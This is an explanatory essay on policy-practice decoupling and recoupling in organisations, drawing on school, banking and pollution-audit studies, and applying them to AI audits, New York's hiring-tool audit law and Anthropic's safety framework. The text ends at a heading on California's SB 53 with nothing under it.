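# Recoupling and the defence of process: can AI paperwork reduce real risk?

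## What is recoupling, and what did Hallett find?

In the sociology of organisations, recoupling is a change in which a policy once loosely tied to daily practice becomes tightly tied to it. Its opposite, decoupling, is a gap between formal policy and actual practice. For example, a hand-washing rule that hospital staff ignore is decoupled. It is recoupled if a new head nurse starts watching the sinks and the staff begin to wash their hands.

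Both ideas bear on a dispute about artificial intelligence. Companies that develop advanced AI publish safety frameworks, which are written policies that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They also commission audits and disclose test results. Critics say this paperwork has little to do with what the companies do. Defenders answer that formal commitments can come to govern practice, that companies hire staff and develop skills in order to meet them, and that outsiders can enforce written promises. The critics' argument and the best-known counterexample to it both come largely from research on schools.

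### Why organisations adopt policies they do not follow

The American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan developed the theory of decoupling partly from observations of schools around San Francisco. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) started from the fact that researchers who watched people at work kept finding that formal structure had little to do with the work itself. This contradicted the standard view that organisations have departments, job titles and written procedures because these coordinate complicated work efficiently.

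Modern societies hold shared beliefs about how a proper school, hospital or firm should run, and laws, professions and public opinion spread those beliefs. Meyer and Rowan called them myths in the anthropologist's sense, meaning that people accept them without checking, whether or not they are true. *Uninhibited Institutionalisms* (Alvesson, Hallett and Spicer, 2019) describes an institutional myth as an idealised account of how organisations ought to operate, and organisations gain legitimacy by conforming to it. "Accountability" and "professionalism" are both myths of this kind.

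An organisation that builds the expected structures therefore looks sound to the people it depends on. A bank is more willing to lend to a firm with a personnel department and a proper accounting system, whether or not either improves the firm's products. This legitimacy brings the organisation resources and stability, and improves its chances of survival.

Conforming to the myths also causes problems. Because the myths are general, a procedure that suits the average classroom will suit some classrooms badly. Myths from different sources can also conflict, as when a school must follow a standard curriculum and also respect each teacher's professional judgement. Enforcing every rule would disrupt the work, but abandoning the rules would deprive the organisation of its legitimacy. Organisations therefore keep the formal structure visible and let the work differ from it. Managers stop checking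 closely whether the two match and rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith".

Nobody has to be lying for this to happen. The teachers in a decoupled school may teach very well; they just don't teach the way the official plan lays down. The theory fits some organisations much better than others, and decoupling is most likely under these conditions:

- The organisation's output is hard to measure. A customer can reject a faulty bolt, but a parent cannot easily tell how much of a child's progress is due to the school.
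- Its goals are ambiguous. A hospital can undertake to treat patients without undertaking to cure them, and a school can undertake to graduate pupils without specifying how much they will have learned.
- Nobody inspects the work closely. An organisation that lives on its reputation has a reason to avoid inspection, which can turn up evidence of failure.
- People inside and outside the organisation rely on good faith. They assume that a certified teacher with an approved curriculum is teaching that curriculum.

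These conditions can change. A standardised test gives outsiders a number to look at, and a new manager may decide to inspect. Managers can also create some of these conditions by keeping goals vague or making inspection a formality.

The evidence for decoupling is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. Many of the large statistical studies that followed measured only whether an organisation had adopted a given structure and, as Alvesson and colleagues point out, did not examine how that structure related to practice. They are good evidence that organisations copy one another's structures, but much weaker evidence that organisations then ignore them. Alvesson and colleagues also note that another founding text of the same school, by Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, implies something closer to the opposite of decoupling. If people absorb a template so thoroughly that they cannot imagine working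 differently, it should strongly shape their daily work.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that growing demands for accountability and transparency were pushing organisations to align their policies with their practices. They thought this made the familiar gap between the two, which they called policy–practice decoupling, harder to maintain. They drew attention to a different gap, means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but the policy does not achieve its purpose.

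Policy–practice decoupling occurs when, for example, an AI developer promises to test every new model for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, then releases a model without running the tests. If the developer runs every test it promised, but the tests are too weak to reveal what the model can do, the problem is means–ends decoupling. The developer has kept its word, but the public is no safer.

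Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to be common where outcomes are hard to measure, where people inside the organisation champion an outside cause, and where the organisation faces fragmented outside demands. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study of people who work on ethics inside technology companies, applies these conditions to AI ethics and concludes that the field is a good candidate for such decoupling. That conclusion is based on how well the conditions fit rather than on measurements of whether ethics programmes reduced harm. The study itself found that the workers had little organisational support and had to bargain with colleagues one by one to get anything done.

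Critics often call the gap between principles and practice in AI "ethics washing", meaning that a company advertises its principles for the sake of its reputation. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers working with generative AI, usefully narrows the term to companies that fail to turn their published principles into regular practice. That failure can come from unclear mandates or from performance targets that leave ethics out.

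Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, go further and dispute the assumption that somebody must be at fault. They argue that people who build AI systems often hold real ethical commitments, but their profession and institution shape which concerns make it into the design and which are narrowed or put off. If this is right, an outsider can infer little from a gap between principle and practice about whether the people involved were sincere.

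### Accountability comes to Costen Elementary

Meyer and Rowan explained why policy and practice drift apart. In "The Myth Incarnate" (*American Sociological Review*, 2010), Tim Hallett, a sociologist at Indiana University, studied a case in which policy and practice came back together. The title refers to an institutional myth put into practice, in this case accountability, the belief that schools should answer for their educational results. In American school policy, this belief usually came with surveillance, rewards and punishments, often based on test scores.

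Hallett did two years of ethnographic research, observing and interviewing people in a school he called Costen Elementary. He had already written about the school in a chapter of *Distributed Leadership in Practice*, a book edited by Spillane and Diamond (2007) that came out of a five-year study of school leadership in and around Chicago. Carver (2008), in a review of the book, notes that all the schools in it were "improving" when the researchers chose them, although they had the usual difficulties of city schools, such as tight resources and a shifting population of pupils.

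Teachers at Costen were used to deciding largely for themselves what happened in their classrooms, as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. Under this arrangement, a school can endorse accountability in general terms without anybody having to teach differently.

That changed when a new principal, whom Hallett calls Mrs. Kox, arrived and took accountability literally. According to Carver, who credits her with good intentions, she began to visit classrooms regularly, introduced new grading procedures, reviewed teachers' lesson plans, and set out to align the curriculum and teaching with the school district's standards. Each measure removed one of the conditions that had kept policy and practice apart. The classroom visits replaced good faith with inspection, and the district standards gave her definite criteria for inspecting. She recoupled policy and practice through ordinary supervision.

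The teachers called the result "turmoil". Under the old order, they had known what to expect from a principal and what counted as doing the job well, and they had now lost much of that certainty. They resisted together. Castro (2009), also reviewing *Distributed Leadership in Practice*, quotes the book's description of the teachers as "leaders of organizational rebellion".

Much of the struggle was over what the changes meant. Administrators saw accountability as a rational reform that would improve the school, while teachers thought it had thrown a working school into disorder. Hallett and his colleague Emily Meanwell later summarised the study in a passage that Carrigan quotes in *Inhabited institutionalism*. They wrote that teachers and administrators recoupled their everyday work to policy mandates and, in dealing with one another, gave these apparently rational policies an irrational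 meaning.

Rank is not the only thing that decides whose meaning wins in such a contest. In *Between Deference and Distinction*, Hallett (2007) used the same fieldwork to explain how a person gains the power to define a situation for others. That person must treat colleagues in ways they find fitting, and must have the kind of knowledge and background the institution values. Colleagues then respond with deference, which the person can use as a resource to frame events in ways others accept. Hallett adds that gender affects these exchanges in some settings. The argument helps to explain how a principal with full formal authority could change what teachers had to do and still fail to persuade them that the change meant accountability rather than turmoil.

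### How far the Costen case reaches

The study establishes that a ceremonial policy can become real, and it gives a detailed account of how. This one case refutes the claim that paperwork adopted for appearances must stay decoupled from practice, but it does not show how often recoupling happens. *A comparison of three organisational levels in one health care region*, a study of Swedish health services introducing person-centred care, also treats the gap between policy and practice as possibly unstable. A policy that staff once ignored can take hold later, and sometimes people come to understand it differently in the process.

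The Costen case offers no measured evidence that recoupling made the school better. Hallett studied people's work and the meanings they gave to it. With one school and no comparison group, the study could not have isolated an effect on pupils' learning even if scores had changed sharply. Castro writes that the school's performance "ultimately suffers", but gives no figures and mixes up the names of the school and the principal, so the remark is weak evidence that recoupling did harm.

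The case also doesn't show that recoupling has to end in revolt. At Hillside, another school in the same book, the principal also reviewed lesson plans, along with folders of pupils' writing, and both reviewers present this as a success. Castro attributes the trouble at Costen to Mrs. Kox imposing her reforms from above on teachers who weren't used to working together on teaching. This is one reviewer's reading of a handful of schools that differed in many other ways. Still, the two principals monitored teachers in much the same way and got opposite receptions, so it is hard to blame the monitoring itself.

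Hallett's broader approach is called inhabited institutionalism. It holds that rules and cultural ideals shape what people do, while people's interactions shape what those rules and ideals come to mean in a given place. Hallett and Hawbaker (2020), in *The Case for an Inhabited Institutionalism in Organizational Research*, recommend shifting attention from heroic individuals to social interaction and "coupling configurations", the various ways in which an ideal, an organisation and its people's daily interactions can be linked. Some of these links can be tighter than others. For example, a restaurant's written rules may match the public ideal of hygiene exactly, so an auditor who read only the rules would find nothing wrong, even though an experienced cook tells a new one to skip the gloves during a rush.

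Scholars in this tradition use tight and loose coupling as value-neutral terms for how closely practice follows an ideal. A neo-Nazi group whose members live by their creed is tightly coupled to it. Similarly, an AI company that follows a poor safety framework to the letter has closed the gap between policy and practice, and has made its poor policy more consequential. Evidence that a company keeps its commitments answers the charge of hypocrisy, but showing that the commitments reduce risk requires separate evidence.

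*Teachers' Work in Trying Times* (Rooney, 2015), a later study, shows more fully how tight coupling can burden the people who work under it. Rooney spent two school years observing and interviewing 17 teachers in two high-poverty urban elementary schools, one high-performing and one low-performing under "adequate yearly progress", the federal measure at the time. Rooney found that recoupling happened through routines. Teachers had to keep to a set pace through the curriculum, post measurable objectives for their lessons, open with a short exercise called a "Do Now", and follow requirements for how the classroom looked. These demands differed in intensity and pervasiveness between the two schools, and Rooney describes the reform as substantive in one and symbolic in the other. In both, however, the routines made lessons more alike in form and content.

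This research also looked at teachers' working lives and did not test whether pupils learned more. More uniform lessons might have helped some pupils, particularly those with weak teachers. The teachers reported less professional discretion, by which Rooney means the ability to make professional judgements and act on them. They found the work less rewarding, and their relationships with pupils and one another suffered. Accountability policy had made them more responsible for their pupils' results while giving them less say over how to teach.

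## How can paperwork change what an organisation does?

Mrs. Kox closed the gap between policy and practice at Costen Elementary by supervising teachers closely. Researchers have found at least four other ways a formal commitment can come to change behaviour. An organisation may hire people to look after the commitment, and they then insist that it is kept. Critics may hold the organisation to promises it made in public. Managers who are required to write a plan may find problems they had missed. Independent checkers may make it harder to get away with false reports. The evidence on staff and promises comes from case studies, while the studies of planning and checking measured pollution.

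### Hiring people who believe in the policy

An organisation that adopts a policy for show still needs someone to fill in the forms, write the reports and answer questions from outside. András Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, traced the consequences in a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency had officially adopted a budgeting system that allocated money by formula, but its senior officials disliked the system on ideological grounds and kept allocating money by their own judgement.

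To make its decoupled official system look credible, the agency brought in staff who knew how to operate it. These staff believed in the system's methods. As they gained influence, they pressed the agency to budget the way its documents described, which gradually undid the decoupling.

The study covers one agency and doesn't show how often such changes happen or whether budgeting by formula served the public better. The change also depended on the newcomers gaining power. An organisation can hire specialists and still keep them away from its decisions. The ethics workers in technology companies described earlier, who had to bargain with colleagues one by one, were much closer to that position.

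### Promises that critics can quote

The Equator Principles are a voluntary standard under which banks commit to assess and manage the environmental and social risks of the large projects they finance, such as dams and pipelines. The founders included Citigroup, Barclays and eight other banks. In *Global Banks the Environment and Human Rights*, Wright (2011) counted more than seventy financial institutions that had publicly committed to it.

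Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, used interviews and public documents to trace how people talked about the Principles over time. They found two opposing stories. In the success story, the rapid spread of the Principles showed that banks were dealing with the harm their projects caused. In the failure story, critics questioned whether the Principles affected what banks did. Both gradually gave way to a third story, in which banks were moving slowly but inevitably towards a real commitment to sustainability.

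Haack and colleagues call the process behind this change moral entrapment. A bank adopts the standard, and campaigners accuse it of ignoring the standard in practice. The bank defends its reputation by promising to do better, which indirectly admits the gap. Its managers now know that critics can hold them to the new promise as well as the old one. Retreat becomes harder, because the bank would have to disown values it has publicly claimed. Haack and colleagues also allow that people inside the organisation who keep repeating a commitment may start to see it as part of who they are.

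The weakness of this evidence is that it is mostly about language. Haack and colleagues call their evidence that corporate hypocrisy is temporary "tentative", and they did not set out to measure whether dams and pipelines did less damage. A story of gradual progress can also protect a bank from criticism, because every current failure can be excused as a stage in that progress. Years later, the campaign group BankTrack was still making the failure argument. The Law Gazette reported its complaint that, in countries such as the United States and Canada, the fourth version of the Principles only required a consultant to evaluate how a project consulted Indigenous peoples. A project could therefore comply with the Principles and still violate those peoples' rights.

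### Plans that turn up problems

Regulators usually either prescribe a method, such as a particular filter on a chimney, or set a limit on the result and let the firm decide how to meet it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, described another approach, which requires a firm to analyse its own risks and write a plan for reducing them. The regulator does not prescribe what the plan contains. American food-safety rules, for example, require a meat processor to identify the points in its production where contamination could occur and set up controls there. Coglianese and Lazer thought the approach suited industries where firms differ too much for one method to fit them all and regulators cannot easily measure results.

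Writing a plan can change what a firm does because the analysis may show managers something they want to fix. A factory that has to work out where its solvents go, for example, may discover that it is paying for chemicals that evaporate. But a firm may also write its plan and ignore it. It has much less reason to act if the danger it finds is expensive to remove and falls mainly on other people.

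Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied laws in fourteen American states that required manufacturing plants to plan for pollution prevention. Massachusetts, for example, required plants to write a plan but not to carry it out. Bennear compared changes in toxic releases at plants in these states with changes at plants elsewhere. The planning laws reduced releases by roughly 30 per cent, and the effect faded after about six years.

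That is a large effect for a requirement to write a document. It is less certain than an experimental result, because states that chose to pass these laws may have differed from the others in ways the comparison didn't account for. The plants also reported their own releases, so some of the decline could reflect changes in reporting. The effect may have faded because plants made the cheap improvements first and then ran out of them, or because the planning became a routine that no longer revealed anything.

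### Auditors whom the polluter does not choose

The best evidence on independent checking comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant in three seasons, measures its pollution and sends a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

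The rules included serious safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

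For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment to change these incentives. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to a reformed audit system.

| | Ordinary audits (240 plants) | Reformed audits (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
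| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in the first year and an average in the second |
| Rechecks of readings | None that auditors knew of | A random 20 per cent, without warning |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
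| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | About 29 per cent | About 5 per cent |

Staff from independent engineering colleges did the rechecking, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit, by measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the researchers scored each auditor on the gap between the two sets of readings. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the ordinary system, which showed how inaccurate ordinary audits were.

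Ordinary auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, but rechecks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, when only 19 per cent belonged there. Some plants were much cleaner than their audits stated, which suggests that auditors were writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

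The reform made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the reformed group, so the reform did not merely attract more honest auditors. The reform did not end false reporting, since 39 per cent of the particulate readings in the reformed group still fell just below the limit, when only 14 per cent should have.

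Plants under the reformed system also cut their pollution. When the researchers measured both groups about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). In a later summary, Duflo and colleagues put the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of it came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

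The share of readings within the legal limit hardly moved, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. This matches how the regulator used its powers. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered the utility to cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest audit.

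A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the measured effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they gave reasons to think those readings were genuine. They also introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because the pollution levels reported by auditors in the reformed group jumped just when the bonus began. Two years may be too short to see whether the rechecking staff would eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. Gujarat officially adopted the reform in January 2015.

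### When compliance defeats the purpose

An organisation can carry out a policy in full and still not achieve the policy's goal, a failure known as means–ends decoupling. In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) argued that efforts to enforce compliance can make this failure more likely. In an opaque field, outsiders struggle to see what organisations are doing, which actions cause which results, and how large the results are. For example, a shopper cannot tell from a banana how the grower treated the workers. Voluntary standards for sustainable timber, fish and coffee operate in such fields.

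When outsiders can't easily see what firms do, firms are tempted to take the label without bearing the costs of compliance. The bodies that run the standards respond with concrete, uniform rules, strong incentives and shared "best practices", which make cheating harder. But the problems they want to solve have complex causes that vary from place to place, and uniform rules leave little room for local judgement. Suppose a forestry standard requires loggers to leave a ten-metre strip of trees beside streams. An inspector can check this with a tape measure. But on a steep hillside, ten metres may be too little to keep soil out of the water, and the rule gives loggers no reason to leave more.

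Wijen concluded that the trade-off between compliance and achievement is inherent in such fields, but that standard-setters can soften it by designing rules with the whole problem in mind, encouraging firms to adopt the goals as their own, and allowing versions of the standard for particular conditions. The argument is theoretical. Studies had disagreed on whether sustainability standards improve outcomes. Some found clear improvement, some found none, and some found worse performance among adopters. The trade-off would help explain those results, but so would weak enforcement.

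Haack and Schoeneborn, who had both studied the Equator Principles, raised two objections to Wijen's argument in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (2014). First, they argued that means–ends decoupling is not really decoupling, because the original concept concerns how organisations keep their legitimacy, whereas choosing effective means is a technical matter. They added that ends are not fixed points that means can drift away from, since people often discover their goals by working with the means they have. Second, they argued that Wijen's picture is static. Firms that make promises under pressure can become morally entrapped, and continuing argument with critics can bring both their practices and their goals closer to what society wants. A policy that a firm adopted for show might then lead to one that works.

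In the reply *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, Wijen (2015) agreed that symbolic adoption can lead to real implementation, but denied that talking will generally bring the two sides together, because their interests often differ. If a standard demands expensive pollution controls and a firm joined it to gain access to a market, the firm will be tempted to defect however long the conversation lasts. Wijen also thought that opaque fields allow so many readings of the same rule that full agreement is unlikely.

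Whether a factory that faithfully follows a useless rule counts as "decoupled" matters little to the people living downstream. Haack and Schoeneborn have a better point about time, because a standard that looks ineffective today may still be taking hold. But the evidence that sustainability standards take hold in this way is largely what firms and their critics said, so it cannot show whether the harm eventually falls.

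Coupling an organisation's work to its paperwork can turn out badly. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2018), in *The accidental implementation of an institutional ritual*, studied an international non-governmental aid organisation in Sri Lanka whose accounting procedures were largely symbolic. Its daily work nevertheless became coupled to them, and the accounting ritual came to displace the organisation's mission. Researchers usually attribute this kind of coupling to outside pressure, but Ramoglou and colleagues call it accidental. An inspector who checked only whether staff followed the official procedures would have counted the change as an improvement.

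### What separates the successes from the failures

Much depends on whether the checkers can measure the harm itself. The auditors in Gujarat measured pollution, the harm the policy aimed to reduce, so an honest audit was direct evidence of it. An aid organisation's accounts show how it handled its money, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it helped anyone. Wijen's trade-off should be mild where outsiders can measure results, because the rules can let the firm choose its method. It should be most severe where outsiders can check only procedures, because every tightening of the rules shifts effort towards procedure.

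Somebody also has to act on what the checks reveal. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator had cut off the utilities of nearly 10 per cent of the plants in the study at least once, so the owners of the dirtiest plants had good reason to fear an accurate report. If the regulator had been known for ignoring violations, honest audits would probably have changed very little. With the Equator Principles, the pressure came from campaigners, who could threaten only a bank's reputation.

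The people responsible for the policy need some protection from those it inconveniences. Gujarat's ordinary auditors were qualified, had legal duties and could lose their certificates, but they still misreported because the plants could hire other auditors. In the agency Tilcsik studied, the new staff changed practice only once they had enough influence to be hard to ignore.

Even where these conditions hold, the effect may not last. The gains from planning laws faded after about six years, and nobody knows how Gujarat's auditors would have behaved after ten years of the same rechecks by the same colleges. To keep plans and audits reducing harm, regulators probably have to continue measuring that harm and change the checks when people learn to pass them without reducing it.

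## Have audits, disclosures and safety frameworks changed what AI developers do?

The Gujarat experiment could show that honest audits reduced harm because the researchers measured the pollution themselves. Studies of AI can usually establish that a company published something, and sometimes that it changed its product or way of working, but they rarely establish whether the risk fell.

### Face-analysis software before and after an audit

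In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They tested Microsoft's and IBM's products and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, on portraits of members of parliament with a wide range of skin tones. All three were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men, but they misidentified the gender of between 21 and 35 per cent of darker-skinned women.

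The companies received the results in December 2017 in a draft that did not name them, and the researchers published the names two months later. IBM released a new version within 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii within about 190. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Percentage of faces misclassified, May 2017 → August 2018 | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
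|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named in 2018) | 20.8 → 1.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 6.2 → 0.5 |
| Face++ (named in 2018) | 34.5 → 4.1 | 0.8 → 0.5 | 9.9 → 1.6 |
| IBM (named in 2018) | 34.7 → 17.0 | 0.3 → 0.3 | 12.1 → 4.4 |
| Kairos (not named) | not tested → 22.5 | not tested → 0.0 | not tested → 6.6 |
| Amazon (not named) | not tested → 31.4 | not tested → 0.0 | not tested → 8.7 |

The named companies improved greatly, most of all on the group their products had served worst. The comparison with the other two companies, Amazon and Kairos, is limited evidence that the audit caused this. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so those may have been improving as well, and five companies are too few to rule out other differences between them. The timing of the changes is better evidence, as are IBM's and Microsoft's release announcements, which referred to Gender Shades. The companies could not simply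 have trained their software on the test photographs, because they did not have them, although the published study explained how to assemble a similar set.

IBM did assemble one and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. IBM had counted only guesses its software made with at least 99 per cent confidence, which left out many of the mistakes. A customer who relied on IBM's disclosure would have thought the product much more accurate than Raji and Buolamwini found it to be.

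Practice clearly changed, but it is harder to say how much the risk fell. Guessing gender is only one use of face analysis. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of them on whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. IBM's effort to diversify its data also created a new problem, because the company used Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to that use. In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to police. These decisions probably did more to reduce the danger of wrongful arrest, but they followed nationwide protests over racial justice, so the audit was at most one cause among several.

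### New York's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission an independent bias audit every year if they use certain automated tools to screen candidates. They must also post a summary of the audit on their websites and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the tool favours each sex and racial group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a poor one and keep using the tool.

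For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. Eighteen employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

The other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt, unaware of the law or ignoring it. The study calls this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

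The published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but people who work in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor result, because it could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fines. *Null Compliance* also describes an employer that took down an audit with two ratios below 0.8, although the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

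A later and larger search had similar results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits published by November 2024. The audits covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that over 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex. The researchers found that, depending on what the missing data contained, tools that appeared to satisfy the four-fifths rule could often violate it.

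The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law, and a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department was waiting for complaints before it acted, but 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached it. The department has since accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

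The law has therefore produced some documents, but almost no evidence about what happened to job applicants. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs while keeping them elsewhere. This change in practice helps nobody outside the city and may not help applicants inside it, since human recruiters discriminate too. Control over the audits explains much of the contrast with Gender Shades. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the products, ran the tests and published the results. Under Local Law 144, the employer decides whether the law applies, hires the auditor and can withhold an embarrassing result with little risk of being caught.

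### What developers say about the paperwork

Audits of finished products reveal little about how developers treat a requirement during development. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied this in a German-led project at a small AI startup that makes training software for industrial workplaces. The company already held a certificate under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, but its governance had consisted mostly of one officer's knowledge and documents that colleagues rarely read.

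In November 2025, eight members of the development team spent 90 minutes going through 14 requirements drawn from the European Union's AI Act. They sorted their ideas for meeting each one by likely impact and effort.

- Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. The Act calls for automatic logs of events in high-risk systems, and the team needed logs to work out why customers were getting errors. It installed one monitoring tool for both purposes.
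- The team was already meeting other requirements. Its product told users when they were dealing with AI and left decisions to people, so the remaining work was mostly to write this down.
- Technical documentation, formal risk management and data governance felt like empty paperwork. Developers called the benefit of the documentation "negligible" apart from compliance. They already looked for risks while testing and debugging, and thought a formal process would mainly serve auditors.

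Some of the frustration came from the law itself. The Act provides for a simplified documentation template for small companies, but the template had still not appeared eighteen months after the law was enacted. The team also used models that other companies had trained, and struggled to work out what the rules on training data required of it.

This test was small, and its conditions favoured a good result. The company's products were not in the Act's high-risk categories, so it was preparing voluntarily for most of these duties. The first author was the company's governance officer and led the presentation. The logging system shows that a legal requirement can support a useful change, but the team had wanted the system anyway. Seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product improvements for time and resources.

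The developers' judgement of usefulness also calls for some caution, because they valued requirements that helped them or their users and dismissed those that mostly helped outsiders check their work. A company can't be the only judge of whether outsiders need to check it. Even if an engineer learns nothing from a risk record, an investigator may be able to use it after an accident to establish what the company knew.

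*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies covering a much wider range of companies. Before about 2022, practitioners often said they had never tested a system for unfair treatment of different groups, or had done so only because one colleague pushed for it. More recent studies describe dedicated staff, established testing procedures and routine documentation. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards employees' performance targets. Laws also seem to influence what practitioners pay attention to. Privacy came first in four surveys that compared different concerns, and practitioners in Europe often traced their awareness to the EU's data protection law.

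The same review found that many practitioners still lacked training and consistent support from their organisations, and some worried that documentation was becoming a compliance exercise. Most of the studies relied on practitioners' own accounts, with 106 using interviews and only two running controlled experiments. Companies have very probably built up staff and routines, as defenders of formal commitments would expect, but these studies can't show how much safer the companies' products became.

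More staff and committees could weaken control over AI systems. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that regulation can spread authority so widely across legal, compliance, ethics and technical departments that nobody can easily intervene in a system. For instance, a bank could have five teams reviewing its lending software but nobody with clear power to switch it off. Frimpong offers this as a hypothesis and has no data on how often it happens.

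### Anthropic's stronger safeguards

Frontier AI companies make more specific promises. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The version in force in May 2025 required stronger safeguards for models that crossed certain capability thresholds. One threshold was the ability to significantly help a person with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the company could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

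That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), the company said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It added filters that screen for dangerous questions about weapons as users ask them. It also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy to steal it.

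The written policy required this step once Anthropic concluded that it could not rule the danger out. But the company made that judgement itself and could rewrite the requirement. About a week before the release, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by some insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. The safeguards did change what Anthropic did in practice. Their effect on the chance of an attack is unknown, partly because nobody had established how much the model could help an attacker without the safeguards.

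## Can a company's published safety framework be enforced against it?

A company that writes its own safety policy is usually free to rewrite it, as Anthropic did. A law can limit that freedom by making the policy an enforcement hook, a written commitment or record that a regulator, court or outside critic can hold an organisation to. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has done this since January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

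### What SB 53 requires

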